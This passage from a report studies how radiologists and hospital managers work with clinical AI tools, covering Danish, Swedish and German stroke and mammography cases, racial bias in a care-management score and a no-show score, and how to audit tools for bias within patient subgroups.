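|---|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty before seeing the tool's result | Finding every nodule | Judging whether an abnormality is cancer | Little |
| Time | Heavy workload | Under three minutes a case | Heavy workload, but only seven or eight such cases a day |
| Evidence to go back to | Many CT slices with adjustable contrast, older scans | Eight mammogram images, older mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and the atlas |
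| Tool's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes on suspected cancer | An age in years and months |

Lack of time could explain what happened in the breast department but not in the children's department, where even two extra minutes on each of eight bone-age cases would add only about a quarter of an hour to the day. Lack of evidence could explain what happened with bone age, since the radiologist had a single X-ray, but breast radiologists had plenty of images to go back to.

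It matters more whether the evidence can settle the question the tool raises. A chest radiologist can usually decide whether a circled spot is a nodule by scrolling through the scan. A mark on a mammogram suggests cancer, which a radiologist often can't confirm or rule out without more tests. A bone age of 11 years 8 months gives the radiologist no particular spot to check. The lung tool also addressed the chest radiologists' main worry, that they had overlooked something. The breast tool mostly gave radiologists more of the judgements they already found hardest.

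Another possible explanation is that the lung tool was right more often. One chest radiologist said that almost everyone has nodules, whereas few women who have a mammogram have breast cancer. Other things being equal, a mark for a nodule is therefore more likely to be correct than a mark for cancer. If one woman in 200 has breast cancer and the tool wrongly marks half of the healthy women's mammograms, a radiologist would have to dismiss marks on about 100 women's mammograms for each woman with cancer, and few people would keep examining each one carefully for long.

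The researchers took the tools' accuracy from published studies and did not measure it at Urbanside. The three departments differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. A hospital could learn more by changing one thing at a time, for example by giving some breast radiologists an extra minute per case or installing the highlighting software for bone age.

### Nobody knew who was right

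Lebovitz and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the breast radiologists were wise to ignore their tool or missed cancers by doing so, because nobody had full information on what later happened to the patients. They describe a woman whom one radiologist had called back for more images because of a suspicious area that the tool had not marked. After seeing the new images, Dr. L judged the area benign. Following the tool might have spared the woman a second visit, but Dr. L's judgement was also an opinion, and only the woman's later health could confirm it.

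With the lung tool, too, nobody knows whether the two nodules Dr. T added were early cancers or harmless spots that led to unnecessary follow-up scans. Lebovitz and colleagues also warn that people who often change their minds to agree with a tool may take on its errors and biases. Engaging with a tool therefore doesn't necessarily improve a department's diagnoses.

To find out, Urbanside would have to record dismissed marks and check which of those patients were later diagnosed with cancer at the marked spot. Interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds, would be especially informative. In March 2025, RSNA News, published by a North American radiology society, reported that researchers still wanted studies of how AI affects interval cancers and radiologists' decisions.

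### Danish breast screening with a newer tool

Mammography tools have changed since 2019. The University of Helsinki's *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?* cites Danish reports that screening found 12 more cancers per 10,000 screenings, with 25% fewer false positives, after AI was introduced. Ignoring a tool that good would probably do more harm than ignoring the one at Urbanside.

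For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch (2025) observed and interviewed staff at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023. Before one of the hospitals introduced its AI tool, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. The tool then replaced the first reader when it rated the woman's risk as low. Two radiologists still read the other mammograms and could consult the tool's marks and risk score.

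Radiologists in this department responded very differently to the tool. One with more than 30 years' experience often ignored it because it slowed the work down, and feared becoming a "machinist" who served it. Another considered it a more trustworthy first reader than junior radiologists. A third had become more likely to call women back when the tool gave a middling score, even when nothing on the images looked suspicious, but found it easy to overrule a low score. A middling score without a visible abnormality is hard to check, like a bone age at Urbanside, but here it led the radiologist to follow the tool.

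The extra recalls seem at odds with the reported fall in false positives. Both could be true if the tool prevents more unnecessary recalls among low-risk women than it causes among the rest. One radiologist's impression is also weak evidence about the whole service.

One near miss provides the kind of outcome that was missing at Urbanside. The tool had marked dense tissue in a woman's right breast, and two radiologists missed the cancer there. They called her back only because of something else in the same breast, and the colleague who examined her found a large tumour at the spot the tool had marked. That colleague now rechecks the tool's marks and spends much more time on each image. The case shows that dismissing or overlooking a mark can be dangerous, but not how often.

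The new arrangement also made the second reading less independent. If the screen named the tool as first reader, the second reader knew that the tool had rated the case low-risk. One radiologist described zooming in on the tool's marks to look for errors instead of reading the whole image. The University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists*, based on five months of observation in a Danish screening service, likewise describes subtle shifts in where radiologists look and how they interpret what they see. A chest radiologist at Urbanside had avoided this by turning the tool on only at the end, because otherwise her eyes jumped straight to its marks. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can measure how strong this effect is.

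### High trust in a Swedish department

Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, found much less conflict. Between September 2023 and May 2024 they interviewed 12 people in a Swedish radiology department, seven of them radiologists, about software used to detect blood clots in the lungs, among other things. The staff trusted the software highly and did not much mind that they could not see how it reached its results.

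One radiologist described reading scans in parallel with the software and coming to trust it when the two agreed. This is a reasonable start, but when a condition is rare, even a poor tool will agree with the radiologist about most scans. Disagreements are more informative, especially if someone later finds out which reading was right.

The department had other reasons to trust the software. One radiologist said staff had tested it on between a hundred and a thousand of their own cases before introducing it. Radiologists had pushed for it, and one who used it every day answered colleagues' questions and passed their suggestions to the vendor. Such enthusiasm may not be enough, since the children's radiologists at Urbanside had been eager for their tool too.

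Nilsen and colleagues warn that people who liked AI may have been more willing to be interviewed. The remark that the software very rarely raised a false flag also came from a technologist, whose main job is to produce the images. The study supports the idea that staff accept an unexplained tool if they think it works, but it gives no error rates, so it cannot show whether they were right about this one.

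### When managers saw the error themselves

Galsgaard and Buch are among the few researchers who have observed managers dealing with a tool's mistake, which they did at the other Danish hospital. The tool graded osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, on knee X-rays within 25 seconds. Radiographers, who take the images and are not trained to diagnose, then told the patient the result. If the tool found no osteoarthritis, the patient was to have a more detailed MRI scan within two hours.

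On a radiographer's first day with the tool, it found osteoarthritis in a patient's images. A senior radiographer who helped manage the project looked at the images and disagreed, and a senior radiologist also saw no osteoarthritis. The senior radiographer set aside the protocol and sent the patient for an MRI, which the tool's apparent false positive would have prevented.

The developer told the project team that the cause was probably technical. The team was not convinced but struggled to find a remedy. Having a person check every result would use up the staff time the tool was supposed to save. A radiologist on the team proposed training radiographers to check the results, then withdrew the idea because it made no sense to ask them to trust a tool they had to keep checking. The managers decided to keep the error quiet, told staff they were working on a solution and continued as planned.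 The head of the department argued that radiologists would review the images within two to three weeks anyway.

The senior radiographer later regretted intervening and thought it would have been better to see how the tool did next time. The radiographer had come to see the interruption as a threat to a project that could save resources. In Weick's terms, the managers had found an account they could act on, but they still did not know why the tool was wrong or how often it would be wrong again.

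The radiographer who had been using the tool that day drew a different lesson and began taking an extra look at each X-ray and comparing it with the tool's written explanation. Colleagues also spent more time on checks and consultations, although the protocol gave them no role in assessing the images. A radiologist reviewed each X-ray only weeks later, so until then these unofficial checks were the patient's main protection against another such error.

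## Three ways of living with a stroke tool: radiologists in a German university hospital

Radiologists in a German university hospital came to use the same stroke tool for the same task in three different ways, whereas radiologists in the same department at Urbanside mostly treated their tool alike. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) attribute the differences to how the German radiologists interpreted the tool's agreement or disagreement with their diagnoses, and to how confident they were in those diagnoses.

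One of the researchers and an assistant spent two days in the radiology department in autumn 2017, almost two years after the tool arrived. They watched radiologists at work and interviewed 14 of them, from assistant physicians up to a chief physician. The hospital had first studied the tool's accuracy and trained a small group of radiologists, partly on the errors it might make. Nearly all the radiologists then began using it.

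### A score that counts down from ten

An ischaemic stroke happens when a blocked artery cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. In the first hours the damage is hard to see on a CT scan, so doctors grade it with the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS), which divides the area fed by one large artery into ten regions. A score of 10 means no visible damage, and 0 means damage throughout the area (Mair, White and colleagues, 2022, *External Validation of e‐ASPECTS Software for Interpreting Brain CT in Stroke*). Jussupow and colleagues mistakenly describe 10 as the worst result, but a radiologist they quote treats 10 out of 10 as an all-clear.

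The paper does not name the tool. The accuracy test it cites was done on e-ASPECTS, software from the British company Brainomix that gives a score and colours in the regions it classifies as damaged.

Radiologists first had to decide whether the patient was having a stroke, and they had usually done so before they looked at the tool's output. An experienced radiologist can often decide within seconds, and several said the tool was too slow for this. They used it mostly afterwards, when they wrote a detailed report on how severe the stroke was and which parts of the brain it had damaged.

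Because of this order of work, a radiologist mainly learns from each case whether the tool's result matches a judgement she has already formed. The coloured image shows her where the software detects damage but not why, and she seldom finds out straight away whether she or the tool was right. Her opinion of the tool builds up from hundreds of these comparisons.

### Intensifying, deflecting and abandoning

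Jussupow and colleagues sorted the 14 radiologists into three patterns of use.

| | Intensifying | Deflecting | Abandoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Routine, in every stroke case | Superficial, but recommends it to junior colleagues | Minimal, and would like it removed |
| When it agrees | Feels surer of the diagnosis | Takes it as a sign that the tool is accurate | Pays little attention |
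| When it disagrees | Looks for a mistake by either side | Dismisses the result quickly | Dwells on the tool's errors |
| Confidence in own diagnoses | Low to medium | Medium to high | Mostly high |

The first group valued the tool as a backup. One assistant physician liked having a second opinion at four in the morning after an hour's sleep. When the tool disagreed with them, these radiologists reviewed the case again, and one refused to write down a score without understanding it. This is sensedemanding, and it resembles how Urbanside's chest radiologists interrogated their tool's marks.

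Those who deflected the tool thought it was useful for others. A chief physician who had seen many strokes did not let it influence his decisions, but thought it could prompt a first-year doctor to look more closely. Some in this group treated each case as a contest with the software. They also passed on what they had learned about its typical mistakes, which made them the department's main sensegivers. One senior physician opened his interview by explaining these mistakes to the researchers.

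The third group wanted to change their colleagues' opinion of the tool, which is called sensebreaking. An assistant physician with seven years in radiology called it "rarely right" and said that decisions about clot-dissolving drugs rested partly on gut feeling. A senior physician was at first convinced that the tool was accurate but gradually decided it wasn't sensitive enough.

### Shared knowledge of errors

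Like the VA's radiologists, the radiologists here had worked out where their tool was biased. They knew that it sometimes misclassified an old infarct (tissue killed by an earlier stroke) as a new one. A person looking only at the image could make the same mistake, but routinely collected information about the patient's symptoms could quickly rule out a new stroke. The radiologists had also noticed that certain shades of grey on the scan led to wrong results, and they double-checked any finding in those areas.

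Radiologists who used the tool intensively drew on this knowledge to decide which results needed checking. Some of those who deflected the tool used the same knowledge to reject a result without looking at the details of the case. This saved time when minutes mattered, but it meant radiologists could miss a new stroke in a patient with an old infarct.

Such knowledge may also go out of date, and a senior doctor who learned the tool's faults in 2016 may still be teaching them to juniors several versions later. Mair and colleagues ran later versions of e-ASPECTS on scans that experts had already read, and were surprised to find no link between older brain changes and how far the software and the experts disagreed. But their measure combined old infarcts with shrinkage and other signs of ageing, and most patients had at least one of these, so it could easily have missed a problem with old infarcts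 alone.

The later test also found a difference by age that a single radiologist would struggle to notice. Mair and colleagues report that the software agreed with experts on whether there was damage in 77% of patients aged 60 or under and in 64% of older patients. Jussupow and colleagues' interviewees described errors with certain kinds of image, not with certain groups of patients.

### Does confidence explain the pattern?

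Jussupow and colleagues propose that a radiologist's confidence in her own diagnoses, which they call diagnostic self-efficacy, affects which pattern she falls into. A second opinion is more useful to a doctor who doubts herself, and a confident doctor has more to lose if it contradicts her.

The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers judged each radiologist's confidence partly from the same interviews they used to identify the pattern of use. One assistant physician gave a middling score of 7 out of 10 in the survey questions, but the researchers rated this doctor as low in confidence because of remarks about being young and about the quality of diagnosis in general. The remarks may well have reflected the doctor's confidence better than the score did, but a radiologist who tells an interviewer how much the tool helps at night will probably also sound less confident.

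Confidence is also hard to separate from rank. Part of a chief physician's job is to teach, so he might recommend the tool to juniors however skilled he thinks he is. Because the researchers visited only once, they could not observe anyone gain confidence or move from one pattern to another. They suggest that a radiologist might begin by seeking out the tool's results and turn against it after enough errors, as the disappointed senior physician seems to have done.

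The study also can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is, because it covered only fourteen people at one hospital, recruited by referral from one radiologist to the next. It did not compare the accuracy of their diagnoses either, so the radiologists who abandoned the tool may have been just as accurate without it.

### What a score of 10 is worth

The tool had a published sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of 90% to 95%. These figures count brain regions rather than patients, so they don't mean that the tool missed half of all patients with damage. They come from a 2016 test in which the software and six doctors scored 20 brain regions, ten on each side, in each of 34 patients, with an MRI scan as the reference.

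The tool's accuracy for a whole patient differs from its accuracy for a single region, because each extra region is another chance to find damage or raise a false alarm. If the tool detects 46% of damaged regions, as it did in that test, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one of three damaged regions 84% of the time. But with a specificity of 94% per region, it would give a clear result for all ten regions on an undamaged side only 54% of the time.

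Mair and colleagues measured accuracy per patient on 3,035 scans. Experts who read the same scans found damage in a third of them. The table compares the study's results with what a radiologist would expect if she mistook the regional figures for per-patient figures.

| | Regional figures misread as patient figures | Measured per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 74% |
| Specificity | 90–95% | 62% |
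| Scores of 10 that are right | 78–79% | 83% |
| Scores below 10 that are right (PPV) | 71–83% | 50% |

The comparison is inexact because the reference and the software version differ. Still, the misreading matters little for a clear result but a lot for an abnormal one. With a score of 10, the chance that an expert would see damage on the scan falls from 33% to 17%. A score below 10 is right only half the time.

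A scan without visible damage also doesn't rule out a stroke. In a second analysis, Mair and colleagues tested a wider mix of patients than the software was intended for. Of 1,888 patients in whom the software detected no sign of an ischaemic stroke, 636 (34%) turned out to have had one. Experts did no better, at 35%, because half of the patients were scanned within two and a half hours of their first symptoms, when there is often nothing to see.

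The German department's own study had put the tool's accuracy at about 90%, and Jussupow and colleagues contrast this with the complaints of those who abandoned it. In another 2016 test, on 132 patients, e-ASPECTS had a sensitivity of 44%, a specificity of 93% and an accuracy of 87% per region. These figures imply that only about one region in eight was damaged, so software that never marked any damage would have been about as accurate. The department's 90% is therefore weak support for the tool if it was also calculated per region, which seems likely.

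e-ASPECTS is not the only tool with low sensitivity per region. *Validation of automated Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS) software* found a sensitivity of 41% to 57% at a specificity of 89% for automated scoring of scans from a Dutch trial. The senior physician who found the hospital's tool not sensitive enough therefore had a point. "Rarely right" is an exaggeration, but a radiologist who mainly remembers the abnormal scores could get that impression when only half of them are right.

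### When two readings agree

Trust based on agreement is well calibrated only if agreement is a good sign that both readings are right. That depends on whether the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same things.

Suppose a radiologist reads 300 scans, 100 of them with damage. She misses the damage on 30 and correctly calls the 200 undamaged scans clear, so 30 of her 230 clear readings (13%) are wrong. With a specificity of 62%, the tool gives a score of 10 to 124 of the 200 undamaged scans. How much its agreement should reassure her depends on how many of the 30 scans she got wrong also receive a 10.

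| Share of her 30 missed cases that the tool also misses | Chance of damage when both say clear |
|---|---|
| 26%, its average for all damaged scans | 6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 62% | 13% |

In the bottom row, the tool's agreement gives her no information, because it clears scans where she missed damage as often as it clears healthy ones. The top row is correct only if the software detects damage too faint for her to see as well as it detects other damage, which is unlikely. Most radiologists probably fall between the two rows, but nobody at the hospital had measured where.

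Radiologists who used the tool intensively felt surer of themselves when its results matched their own, and Jussupow and colleagues propose that this raises their confidence over time. Their accuracy does not necessarily improve as well.

The radiologists who probed the tool tested it against their own judgement, so whenever it was right and they were wrong, they counted that as the tool's error. This method could never show them that the tool was better than they were at anything. In the 34-patient test, the tool's scores matched the MRI slightly better than the experts' did on average, and much better than the three trainees' did. This supports the senior doctors' view that juniors had the most to gain, although the test was very small.

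Experienced doctors may gain a little too. In *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* (Kobeissi, Kallmes and colleagues, 2023), ten US neurologists and neuroradiologists scored 54 scans with and without the software. Their AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.83 when they used it. A doctor would not notice an improvement this small in daily practice. Some of the researchers worked for Brainomix.

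The tool's errors are far more visible than its correct results. Eight of the 14 German interviews included a specific patient's case, and these cases were mostly about the tool's mistakes, whereas agreement with the tool came up mostly in general descriptions. A vivid error can therefore outweigh many unremarkable correct results in a radiologist's judgment of the tool, even when the department's own figures contradict that judgment. As at Urbanside, the remedy would be to check disagreements against what later happened to the patients. Many stroke patients have a follow-up scan that could be used for this.

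### A clear result as reassurance

One assistant physician said that when nothing looked critical and the tool gave 10 out of 10, they went over the images quickly, without examining every detail. This saves time, but it is risky unless the tool's agreement is strong evidence that the doctor's first impression is right.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call the underlying tendency "AI Omission Trust". They define it as treating a missing alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that the patient is safe, however often the tool misses cases. They argue that it grows as a tool earns trust, because a missing alert then seems to mean more. It also leaves little trace. If a radiologist accepts a false mark, the mark is in the record, but if she relaxes because the tool marked nothing, the missed diagnosis looks like hers alone.

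Karraz and Shahin stress that the idea is a theoretical proposal, and they leave it to later studies to show that the tendency can be measured separately from automation bias. A clear e-ASPECTS result does mean that visible damage is less likely, so some reassurance is justified, and the mistake is to relax more than the evidence warrants.

Their argument fits some tools better than others. A common safeguard is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the tool's. They claim this can't help when the tool stays silent, because nothing prompts clinicians to make that judgement. That is true of a sepsis tool that never sends an alert. But a stroke tool scores every scan it can process, and a hospital could withhold a score of 10 until the radiologist has finished her own reading. The score also stays in the record, so the hospital could later count how many missed strokes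 received it.

Few of the VA's radiologists admitted to reading negative scans less carefully, and the German remark comes from only one person, so it is unclear how common the habit is.

### One profession, several readings of AI

Work role can divide radiology staff as much as confidence does. For *The AI of the Beholder*, Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) interviewed 40 people in English radiology, many of them in breast screening. They spoke to 16 front-line staff, 8 managers with a clinical background, and 16 leaders of the field (academics and officers of professional bodies).

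Front-line staff tended to see AI as an antagonist. They worried that it would lead to more recalls and make patients anxious, and that they would lose practice if it read half of the 5,000 mammograms they had to read each year. One dreaded dismissing an AI mark that later proved to be cancer. This seemed worse than overruling a colleague, because two human readers can take a disagreement to arbitration. Leaders saw AI as a chance to renew the profession and shed its dull tasks, though one also spoke of protecting members' jobs.

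The managers thought mainly about staff shortages and efficiency. They wanted AI for booking and invitations as well as for reading images, and they saw old computer systems as an obstacle. One planned to persuade the radiologists gradually with evidence. Another wanted a national order to use AI, so that no colleague's ego could block it. A third doubted that an algorithm could replace instinct built up over years of work.

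These interviews are among the few with middle managers about such tools, but they contain little about living with a tool's faults. The meeting and event notes that Scarbrough and colleagues list are mostly from 2019 and 2020. Many interviewees seem to be discussing AI they expected rather than AI they had used, whereas the German radiologists had two years of results to interpret.

The English study suggests another explanation for the German findings. Scarbrough and colleagues argue that people judge AI by how it affects their relationship with those they serve, whether patients, the hospital or the profession. A German chief physician who recommended the tool to juniors may have judged it as a teacher responsible for a department, while an assistant physician who relied on it at night may have judged it as a doctor alone with a patient. Comparing doctors of the same rank who differ in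 confidence would help separate the two explanations, but it would take many more than 14 people.

In England, staff even disagreed about what the tools would do. A front-line interviewee feared that AI would cause excessive recalls, while a manager expected fewer recalls and biopsies. Local validation could have shown which of them was right about a particular tool.

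## How racial bias came to light in two scores: care management and missed appointments

The clinicians in the cases so far learned which kinds of patient or image their tools got wrong, but none of the studies describes a clinician noticing that a tool did worse for one racial group. People did uncover racial bias in two American cases, both involving scores used away from the bedside. One was used to choose patients for extra care, and the other to predict who would miss an appointment.

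### A score for need that predicted cost

The first score comes from the commercial software mentioned at the start, which used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Health systems use such scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

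The researchers had the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

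The software did not use race as an input, but its scores were still biased. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists less often because she can't get time off work or doesn't trust the doctors, so her bills are smaller. A model trained on bills gives patients with records like hers a lower score. This is correct as a prediction of cost, because their bills will probably be smaller next year too, but it means she has to be sicker than the other patient to get the same score.

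Black patients were more often in her position. Their care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias by asking whether patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race:

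E[outcome | score, Black] = E[outcome | score, White]

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs but very different levels of illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A manager who tested the software in the industry's usual way, by how well it predicted cost, would have found nothing wrong. The Society of Actuaries had used that measure to compare the ten most widely used tools of this kind.

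Simple totals would also have given her false reassurance. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 19% of those enrolled in the programme, so they might even have seemed to be favoured. But they were much sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic illnesses against 1.2, so 19% was too low.

### How much a better label changes

The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. No real model could do this, because the procedure uses illnesses that the model would have to predict.

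A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% with avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with active chronic conditions. So the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share was still well below 46.5%.

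The top 3% of patients chosen by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, which is a drawback if the programme exists mainly to save money. But the illness model's top group also had 14.8% of the active chronic conditions, up from 10.5% for the cost model, which is closer to what a programme for patients with complex needs is supposed to achieve.

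The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This label cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### What doctors' discretion left in place

The hospital referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and insurance claims and were asked to consider whether the patients would benefit from the programme. If clinicians could have corrected the bias at any point, it was during this review.

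Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with the patients four other rules would have chosen to fill the same number of places.

| How patients are chosen | Share who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
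| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness, ignoring the score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment was only 0.9 percentage points better for Black patients than a random choice among patients with similar scores. Choosing the sickest of those patients would have added 8.6 points, so the doctors removed about a tenth of the bias they could have. Even that estimate may be too high, because the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

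The third rule in the table enrols as many people at each score as the hospital did, yet it produces most of the change that would come from ignoring the score altogether, so the 55th-percentile cut-off was not the main obstacle. The rule's results differ from the hospital's because it ranks all patients with similar scores by illness, which no single doctor was in a position to do.

A doctor decided about one patient at a time. She could sensibly enroll a White patient with four chronic illnesses, since he was ill and could use the help. She could not see that a Black patient on a colleague's list had the same score and five illnesses. She also had no reason to look, because the score was supposed to measure need, so patients with the same score should have needed the programme equally. She had no false alarm to annoy her and no mark on a scan to disagree with, so nothing interrupted her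 in Weick's sense.

This explanation is partly inference, because the researchers did not interview the doctors. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient belonged to and whether she lived in a nursing home, so the figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone. The enrolled patients were no sicker than patients picked at random with the same scores would have been, which suggests that doctors were choosing on other grounds or that these rules left them little choice. Experiments that show clinicians a deliberately biased tool test more directly whether they notice the bias.

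### Double-booking the people least likely to come

The second score predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. Clinics can use it to overbook, giving two patients the same slot in the expectation that one will not come. According to HealthLeaders, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) lost about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year, and its record software from Epic included a no-show model.

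Sara Murray, who led the work at UCSF, is a middle manager as this report uses the term. She lists her jobs in *Using the EHR and data science to change how we deliver healthcare* as associate chief medical information officer, head of an analytics team and practising hospital doctor. Murray, Wachter and Cucina (2020) published the case as *Discrimination By Artificial Intelligence In A Commercial Electronic Health Record*.

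They began with the model's inputs, which included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class. If such a model decides which patients to double-book, a patient could get a worse appointment partly because of her religion. When both patients turn up, the doctor has to see two people in the time meant for one.

Murray's team then built its own model from the appointment's time and day of the week, how far ahead it was booked, and the patient's previous no-shows. Murray told HealthLeaders that it performed essentially as well as Epic's, so the sensitive inputs had added little or nothing. A later model, built from more than a million primary care appointments, makes this plausible, because its most important predictor was the number of days between the request and the appointment, according to HealthDay.

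But one of the remaining inputs, a patient's record of previous no-shows, carried some of the same information as the inputs the team had removed. Patients miss appointments because they have no car, no childcare or a job they can't leave, and these difficulties are more common in some groups than in others. The UCSF article calls this implicit bias and concludes that overbooking based on such a score would risk taking resources away from vulnerable patients.

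### Who waits longer

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) estimated how large the effect could be. Jercich reports in *Study* that they used data on about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the East Coast. Black patients there missed appointments more often. Efficient scheduling software puts the patients most likely to be absent into overbooked slots or the slots right after them, and the researchers found that this made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others.

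This can happen even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose patients in one group miss 40% of their appointments and patients in another miss 10%. If the clinic books two patients from the first group into the same slot, both will come 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 81% for two from the second, so the clinic has reason to double-book the first group. But a patient from that group who does come has a 60% chance of finding someone else in her slot. She then waits because patients with similar records often miss appointments, even though she kept hers.

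Such a score is not necessarily biased by the definition used here, because its errors may fall equally on both groups. The unfairness comes from how the clinic uses the score.

This also limits what removing inputs can achieve. Samorani and colleagues tried scheduling methods that ignored race, and none was both fair and efficient. Jercich reports that removing socioeconomic information did not eliminate the gap in waiting times either. UCSF's own model might have had the same problem if the hospital had used it for overbooking, because a model that predicts absences as well as Epic's will probably pick out many of the same patients.

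Using race openly did work in the researchers' tests. Their software minimised the waiting time of whichever racial group it expected to wait longest, which removed the gap at a similar cost to the clinic. A clinic would have to record race and schedule by it, which discrimination law may or may not permit.

### Changing the use of the score

UCSF decided to keep its score but use it only to help patients keep their appointments, with reminders, phone calls or a paid ride. If the score wrongly predicts that a patient will be absent, she gets a reminder she did not need instead of having to share her slot with another patient. A group with higher scores gets more help rather than longer waits.

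The staff had also looked for ways to help patients get to their appointments. Alongside the prediction work, UCSF describes interviews in which patients said what they needed.

In a pilot in 12 departments, no-shows fell by an average of 9%. HealthLeaders mentions no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Even if the whole health system achieved the same reduction, it would still lose well over 200,000 slots a year. An executive who mainly wants full clinics could reasonably object that overbooking would recover more of those slots.

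Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland between January and September 2022. The hospital's model, built without race as an input, predicted each patient's chance of missing an appointment. Schedulers phoned a random selection of patients with at least a 15% chance and offered transport or a telehealth visit to those who described a difficulty. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that no-show rates were 36% lower among Black patients who got a call than among those who did not. Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers helped lead the trial, says the calls improved attendance most clearly among Black patients.

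A reminder alone may do much less. *Nudging New York* studied 53,149 visits at clinics for disadvantaged patients and found that reminders had little effect overall. Attendance depended most on whether the patient had a regular doctor, and next on how long she had to wait for the appointment. A clinic can change both without predicting who will miss an appointment.

Some vendors now recommend the same use. Azara Healthcare presents its no-show model as a way to prioritise outreach and says the model leaves out race, ethnicity and postcode. It does include transport and childcare problems, so the person making the call at least knows what to offer.

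Changing how the hospital used the care-management score would not have fixed the problem, because the hospital already used it only to offer help. The harm was that Black patients missed out on that help. If a no-show score underestimated absences in one group, that group would miss out on outreach in the same way.

### Two ways of finding a bias

Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial bias in the care management score by comparing tens of thousands of patients, while Murray and her colleagues found it in the missed-appointment score by reading the list of inputs and thinking through what would happen to a double-booked patient. Neither method would have worked well on the other score.

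Checking the inputs of the care-management software would have revealed little, because race was not among them and diagnoses, drugs and past costs all looked reasonable. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue more generally that removing suspect data is a weak safeguard, since most of what remains is biased too. But asking what the software predicted could have raised suspicion, and any manager can easily ask a vendor that.

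Comparing patients across groups, on the other hand, might not have revealed a problem with the no-show score. If the score predicted absences equally well for every group, an analyst would have reported it as accurate, and the clinic would have gone on double-booking the same people.

Knowing whether a model uses race is not enough to judge whether it is biased. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* describes a kidney-function formula that used race and overestimated Black patients' kidney function, which delayed their referral for transplants. In Samorani and colleagues' scheduling, however, using race removed harm, and leaving race out of the care-management software did not prevent bias.

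### A subgroup audit

A hospital can check an alert for bias with a subgroup audit, which compares the tool's errors in different groups of patients. The audit needs the full list described at the start, with every patient's alerts and eventual diagnosis. In the invented example below, the tool has the same specificity in both groups, and 4% of each group have the condition.

| | Group A | Group B |
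|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 360 | 40 |
| Correct alerts | 288 | 26 |
| False positives | 864 | 96 |
| PPV | 25% | 21% |
| Plausible range for the PPV | 23–28% | 15–29% |
| Missed cases | 72 | 14 |
| Share of cases missed | 20% | 35% |
| Plausible range for the share missed | 16–24% | 22–50% |

The PPVs are close, so nurses who judge the tool by its false alarms would consider it equally good for both groups. But it misses 35% of the cases in group B and only 20% in group A, and an audit that checked only PPV would not detect this difference.

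The plausible ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved each figure. The share missed in group B might be only slightly higher than in group A, or more than twice as high, because the estimate comes from 40 cases. The hospital would need about 90 cases, or some 2,200 patients from group B, to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. A quarter of the data would include only ten cases, and if the tool missed three of them, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

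A small hospital that finds no clear difference has therefore not shown that its tool is fair. It can add more years of data or pool its data with other hospitals', although the tool may have changed over those years or may perform differently elsewhere. Comparing more groups also raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. If a hospital compares ten groups for which the tool works equally well, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look different by the usual statistical test.

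The audit is also reliable only if its record of who was ill is accurate. If auditors had tested the care-management score against patients' bills for the following year, they would have concluded that it was fair, however many patients they included.

### Few reports from hospital staff

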